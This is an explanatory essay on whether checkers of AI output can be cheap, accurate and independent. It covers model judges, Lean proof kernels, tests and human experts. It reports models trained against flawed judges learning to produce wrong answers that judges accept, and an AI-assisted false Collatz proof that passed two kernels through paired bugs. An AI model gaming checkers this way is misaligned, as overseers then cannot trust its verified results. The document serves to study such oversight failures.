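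The figure of 0.53 probably overstates how much of this comes from the checker. Xin did not separate shared answer forms from shared difficulty, and calculated the correlation without the human labels that the study also collected, so some of the clustering may reflect problems that the model finds hard. Xin argues that adding more checkers would not help, because the answers are alike. That is true if the added checkers fail on the same forms, but a checker that can read those forms would remove the errors.

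### Can an overseer restore independence?

One option is to keep a checker out of training and use it only to evaluate the result. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with a panel and found that the weak judge's rising scores were misleading. A separate medical benchmark supported this finding, as the model's score on it peaked partway through training and then fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends watching for a growing gap between the training checker's scores and the held-out checker's, because a constant gap may only mean that one of them is more lenient.

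But a held-out checker may share the training judge's blind spots. Zhou gave the trained model's answers to judges that had no part in its training. A Gemma judge's false acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%, and a Llama judge's from 48% to 57%. Even a rule that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to approve let through 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. The increases were larger when that rule was used as the reward. The panel's false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%, and a held-out judge's from 56% to 85%.

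Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a stronger held-out judge can also overrate answers. They trained small judges to imitate a larger one, used the small judges' scores as rewards to train other models, and had the larger judge evaluate the results. When the small judges reasoned in writing, the trained models scored very well with the larger judge by giving a formulaic kind of answer that it overrated. GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judges, overrated these answers too. A small gap between the training judge's scores and a held-out judge's is therefore weak evidence that the answers are as good as their scores.

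Another option is to rotate checkers during training. If one checker passes 95% of type B errors and 5% of type A, and another does the reverse, alternating between them passes half of each, so training no longer favors either type. Rotation doesn't help if both checkers are weak on type B. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) gives some indirect support. It planted flaws in a checker of arithmetic answers, and a model that exploited one of them ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. But the model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

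Gao and colleagues considered a related remedy, retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback as training proceeds. Their formula for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the same amount of training into k such stages adds βd log k to the final gold score. They did not test this prediction, which relies on simplifying assumptions.

Fresh audits against ground truth are the most direct remedy, because they measure the generator's current errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own output at the start and end of training. But an audit can reveal a problem without solving it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, replacing the flawed checker with a correct one every tenth step let models that would otherwise have stopped improving continue to improve slowly. Preventing the worst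 failures took a correct check every second step, and even then the models kept producing the feature that triggered the flaw.

Which answers get the true labels also matters. In another study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a model trained on its own majority answers. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. A different team retrained judges on the flaws that a model had found. This prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused, but a fresh search found new flaws that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

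Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer. Telling the judge to recompute the answer left its false acceptance rate on the trained model's errors at 72%, but making it write down its own answer before comparing cut the rate to 1.2%. When Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the generator's answer and used that verdict as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers are easy to compare. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that usually got coding problems wrong, committing to an answer first made the gap slightly larger.

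## Can one check be cheap, accurate and independent at once?

Freivalds' test has all three properties, but only for matrix products. It takes about n<sup>2</sup> operations to check the product of two n × n matrices. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proved that even the best possible method of computing the product takes about n<sup>2.25</sup>.

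A *proof checker* comes close to the same combination for any mathematical claim that someone can write in its formal language. OpenAI and Anthropic use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker.

### How Lean checks a proof

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean has two main parts. The larger part translates what people or AI models write, including shortcuts, into a minimal language in which every logical step is explicit. The smaller part, the *kernel*, checks those steps one at a time. Only the kernel has to be free of errors, because a mistake in translating a proof can't make the kernel accept an invalid step.

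Suppose a proof uses the rule "a number divisible by 4 is even" to conclude that 12 is even. It must also show that 12 is divisible by 4. The kernel confirms that this is what the rule requires, and that the rule has been proved or is one of Lean's three standard axioms. If the proof shows only that 12 is divisible by 6, the kernel rejects the step even though the conclusion is true, and the author has to fill the gap.

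The kernel is deliberately simple. *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a project that collects problems for theorem-proving software, argues that a weak system is easier to trust because it handles only small steps.

Checking takes little compute because the kernel only follows the finished proof, which leaves out the thousands of failed approaches the generator may have tried. The kernel also has no training data, so it can't have learned the same errors as the generator from the same textbooks. A language model that judges a written proof may accept a false step for the same reason that the generator did.

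### The proof that VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square matrix, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant adds some products of entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. Fast methods exist for the determinant, but the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

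Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long and names Claude as its only author. The Lean version has about 73,000 lines, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. Root.cz reported that it passed three independently written checkers. Anthropic stated in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked the proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

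Two other checks suggest roughly how long the kernel needs for a proof of this length. Lean's creator, de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, so the 73,000 lines of the VP ≠ VNP proof would take about 3 seconds at that speed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released in the same month took longer per line. It has 17 million lines, and a kernel called nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 threads. At that rate, the VP ≠ VNP proof would take just over a minute on eight threads. These are rough estimates because some lines take more work to check than others, and they exclude the time to compile the code first.

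Human experts take far longer. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) says that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent nearly all her working time for several weeks on OpenAI's proof of another famous conjecture. She had help from leading specialists and from GPT-6 Astra. But she wanted to understand the proof and explain it to others, which is harder than deciding whether it is right.

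### Who pays for the formal proof?

Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to formalize it by writing it in Lean's language. Doing this by hand can take far longer than writing the ordinary proof. The mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks to formalize, although Lean may already have all the concepts. In 2003, Thomas Hales announced a project to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, and he finished it in 2014.

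AI has made formalizing proofs much faster. Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. A mathematician quoted on the link blog skybrian-links refused to read a 12-page AI-written counterexample and asked for a Lean version instead. Another AI produced one within four hours.

The generator usually does this work, so the overseer only has to run the final check. Even that can take a lot of computing power when a proof is long. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tried to compile the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof on his own computer and ran out of memory. He describes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Some Lean users are now proposing libraries of over a billion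 lines, and de Moura warns that the current way of running additional kernels won't scale that far.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

Kernels are programs and have had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you take any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, which a different programmer had written in a different language.

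*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the cause was two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but a different bug let it accept a wrong name there. The false proof put a wrong name in that part, so both checkers accepted it.

An honest mistake would almost never meet both conditions by chance. An AI that keeps trying until something passes is much more likely to find one that does, so this error looks selected for, or even deliberate. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that both bugs surfaced within about a week, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda's. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after receiving a short example of the problem. The current version of either kernel would have rejected the disproof.

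Kernels can share bugs, so counting them overstates the protection they give. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had ported that part from the official kernel. But when an OpenAI researcher used an AI to find more mistakes in the official kernel, nanoda caught every one.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels, including one called con-leche that Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. Claude's code may therefore now check Claude's mathematics, but this harms independence less than it might seem, because the proof covers everything con-leche accepts, whoever wrote it, and the official kernel checked the proof.

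The proof doesn't cover the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, therefore had AI translate con-leche into another language, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A bug in one language's compiler is unlikely to exist in the other's. To check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib organizations ran both versions along with several other kernels, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

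### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

A kernel can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. Buzzard illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. Setting a, b and c to 0 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false, but Lean still compiles it.

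A mistake that makes a formal statement false will probably come to light, because nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose a company has formal versions of 100 open problems, of which 90 are faithful, five are false by mistake and five are easy by mistake. An AI then proves nine of the faithful ones and all five of the easy ones. Only 10% of the original statements are wrong, but 5 of the 14 with proofs are, or 36%, even though the kernel checked all 14 proofs correctly.

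Someone therefore has to check the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, this check was cheap, accurate and independent. The statement fits on one line, and it was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have built a misunderstanding into it. A separate tool confirmed that the code proves that exact statement. The Lean and Mathlib organizations then certified the statement and the proof separately.

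Other statements take much more work to check. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement relies on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. A reader needs to check only the definitions that determine what the theorem means, but these still take up about 5,600 lines of advanced algebra. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

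He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof does rule out a faulty definition that left a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But if the definition added groups that don't belong, every simple group would still be on the list and the proof would still succeed.

Mathematicians outside the AI companies have found several mismatches between papers and their Lean code. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38, or 13%, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, so the mistake would be the reader's if they assumed that a paper's main theorem had been verified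 because it came with Lean code.

In January 2026, Lean users discussed a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One of them, Tomas Skrivan, recalled that the collection containing its formal statement was mostly AI-generated and had many issues (Lean community, *Zulip Chat Archive*, 2026).

The solution that OpenAI later published has a different kind of mismatch. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper. Lean therefore hasn't checked the written argument, which is the part that other mathematicians will read and reuse. The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem, because a valid proof of the right formal statement is enough, even if the paper argues differently.

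Bastounis and colleagues also proved that faithfully translating every possible mathematical text is a harder problem than deciding whether a program halts, which no computer can do in every case. As with halting programs, an overseer can avoid the hard cases by rejecting an ambiguous statement and asking for a clearer one.

Outside mathematics, often nobody can write the statement to be proved. A proof that one fridge is the best choice for a buyer would need a definition of what the buyer values, and the buyer may not be able to tell whether that definition is right.

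### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Software tests partly avoid this problem. A test gives the right result for one input, rather than defining correct behavior for every input. Running it usually takes a fraction of a second, and the computer compares the actual result with the expected one exactly. But someone has to choose the expected result. If the same model writes the program and the tests, a misreading of the task can end up in both.

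Many of the coding agents that repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment measured the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. A correct program that checks whether they fit inside a circle of radius 6 would therefore answer yes. A model with this misunderstanding would write a program that answers no and a test that expects no, so the program would pass.

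A different author may help only a little with a mistake this common. Among the faulty programs in that experiment, pairs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs only slightly less often than pairs from the same system. If one program in a pair that failed on the same inputs had supplied the expected results for testing the other, the tests would probably have found nothing wrong. This is only an analogy, because test authors usually work out each expected result separately instead of running a second program.

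The size of the benefit depends on the kinds of errors the generator makes. Suppose that out of 1,000 programs, 150 have ordinary bugs and 50 rest on a misreading of the task. Tests catch 90% of the ordinary bugs, whoever writes them. The model that wrote the program repeats its misreading in the tests 80% of the time, while a different author makes the same misreading 20% of the time. A test based on the right reading always catches the misreading.

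| Author of the tests | Ordinary bugs missed | Misreadings missed | Share of all faulty programs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 15 | 40 | 27.5% |
| Different author | 15 | 10 | 12.5% |

More tests from the same model could reduce the 15 but not the 40. As models get better at avoiding ordinary bugs, misreadings will make up more of the remaining errors, and it will matter more who writes the tests.

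A misreading can also appear only in the tests. A correct program then fails them, and an agent told to revise its code until the tests pass will replace the correct program with a wrong one.

Some tests depend less on how the model reads the task. Any test can reveal a crash, and a test of a sorting program can confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, without anyone working out the expected list. Examples from the customer are better still, because they contain information the model didn't supply. Tests written by human programmers also come from outside the model, although wrong programs can still pass them.

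### Human experts

Experts can check things that nobody has formalized, including whether the task itself makes sense, but they are by far the most expensive checkers, especially in difficult mathematics. When Hales and Samuel Ferguson submitted their proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, twelve referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct.

People with less time miss many errors. In a study by Wen and colleagues, people who had ten minutes to check each program accepted 30% of the wrong ones, even before the model that wrote the programs was trained against a reward model. A specialist with several weeks would probably do better, but specialists also make mistakes. In 2019 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof of a conjecture he had helped formulate, and the proof turned out to be wrong.

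People and models do not always miss the same errors, as a single case shows. The mathematician quoted on skybrian-links read an AI-written document without noticing that it described a standard construction incorrectly. Another AI found the mistake and proved that the argument failed.

Kohli's panel of nine model judges gives some evidence in the other direction. When all nine got an item wrong, a person chosen at random would have disagreed with them about 65% of the time. This comparison favors people. It also concerns the meaning of everyday sentences, so it may not tell us much about experts who review code or proofs.

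An expert's independence also depends on how they do the review. Moshkovitz and her colleagues used an OpenAI model to help them understand OpenAI's proof. That saves time, but a reader who relies on a related model's explanation could miss the same gap that the original model missed. The risk was smaller here because OpenAI had also released a Lean version.

Experts and proof checkers work well together because they are good at different things. When a company announced an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026, Aaronson said he believed it before he understood it because it had passed the proof checker Lean and human experts had already gone over it and understood it. Lean can check millions of steps that no person would have time to read, and experts can check whether the theorem is the one Aaronson and his co-author had in mind.

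### Six kinds of checker compared

These ratings assume that a language model produced the work. The "same model" is the one that produced it, and "another model" comes from a different model family.

| Checker | Cheap? | Accurate? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes, once a formal proof exists. Checking takes seconds to hours of computation, but long proofs need large machines. | Almost perfectly, for the formal statement. Known bugs took very unusual proofs to exploit. | Yes for the steps, because the kernel has no training data. Not for the statement, if the same model wrote it. |
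| Human-written tests | Cheap to run but expensive to write, because a programmer has to work out the expected results. | Partly. They cover only some inputs, so wrong programs can pass. | Mostly. The author has a different origin, but an unclear specification can mislead both author and model. |
| Model-written tests | Yes. A model writes them quickly and a computer runs them. | Partly. The comparison is exact, but the expected result may be wrong. | Poorly, if the same model wrote the code, because it can misread the task the same way twice. |
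| Same model | Usually, for one check. Repeated checks can cost more than the work. | Varies by task. It does better on puzzles than on questions that depend on recall. | Poorly. It tends to repeat its mistakes and then accept them. |
| Another model | About as cheap as the same model, if it is of similar size. | Depends mainly on how capable it is. A weak outside model can find fewer errors than the original. | Partly. It has no preference for the work as its own, but strong models share many mistakes. |
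| Human experts | No. A review can take hours or weeks of skilled work. | Fairly, with enough time. Hurried reviewers miss many errors. | Fairly. They learned differently from models, but convincing work can fool them, and they may rely on AI to understand it. |
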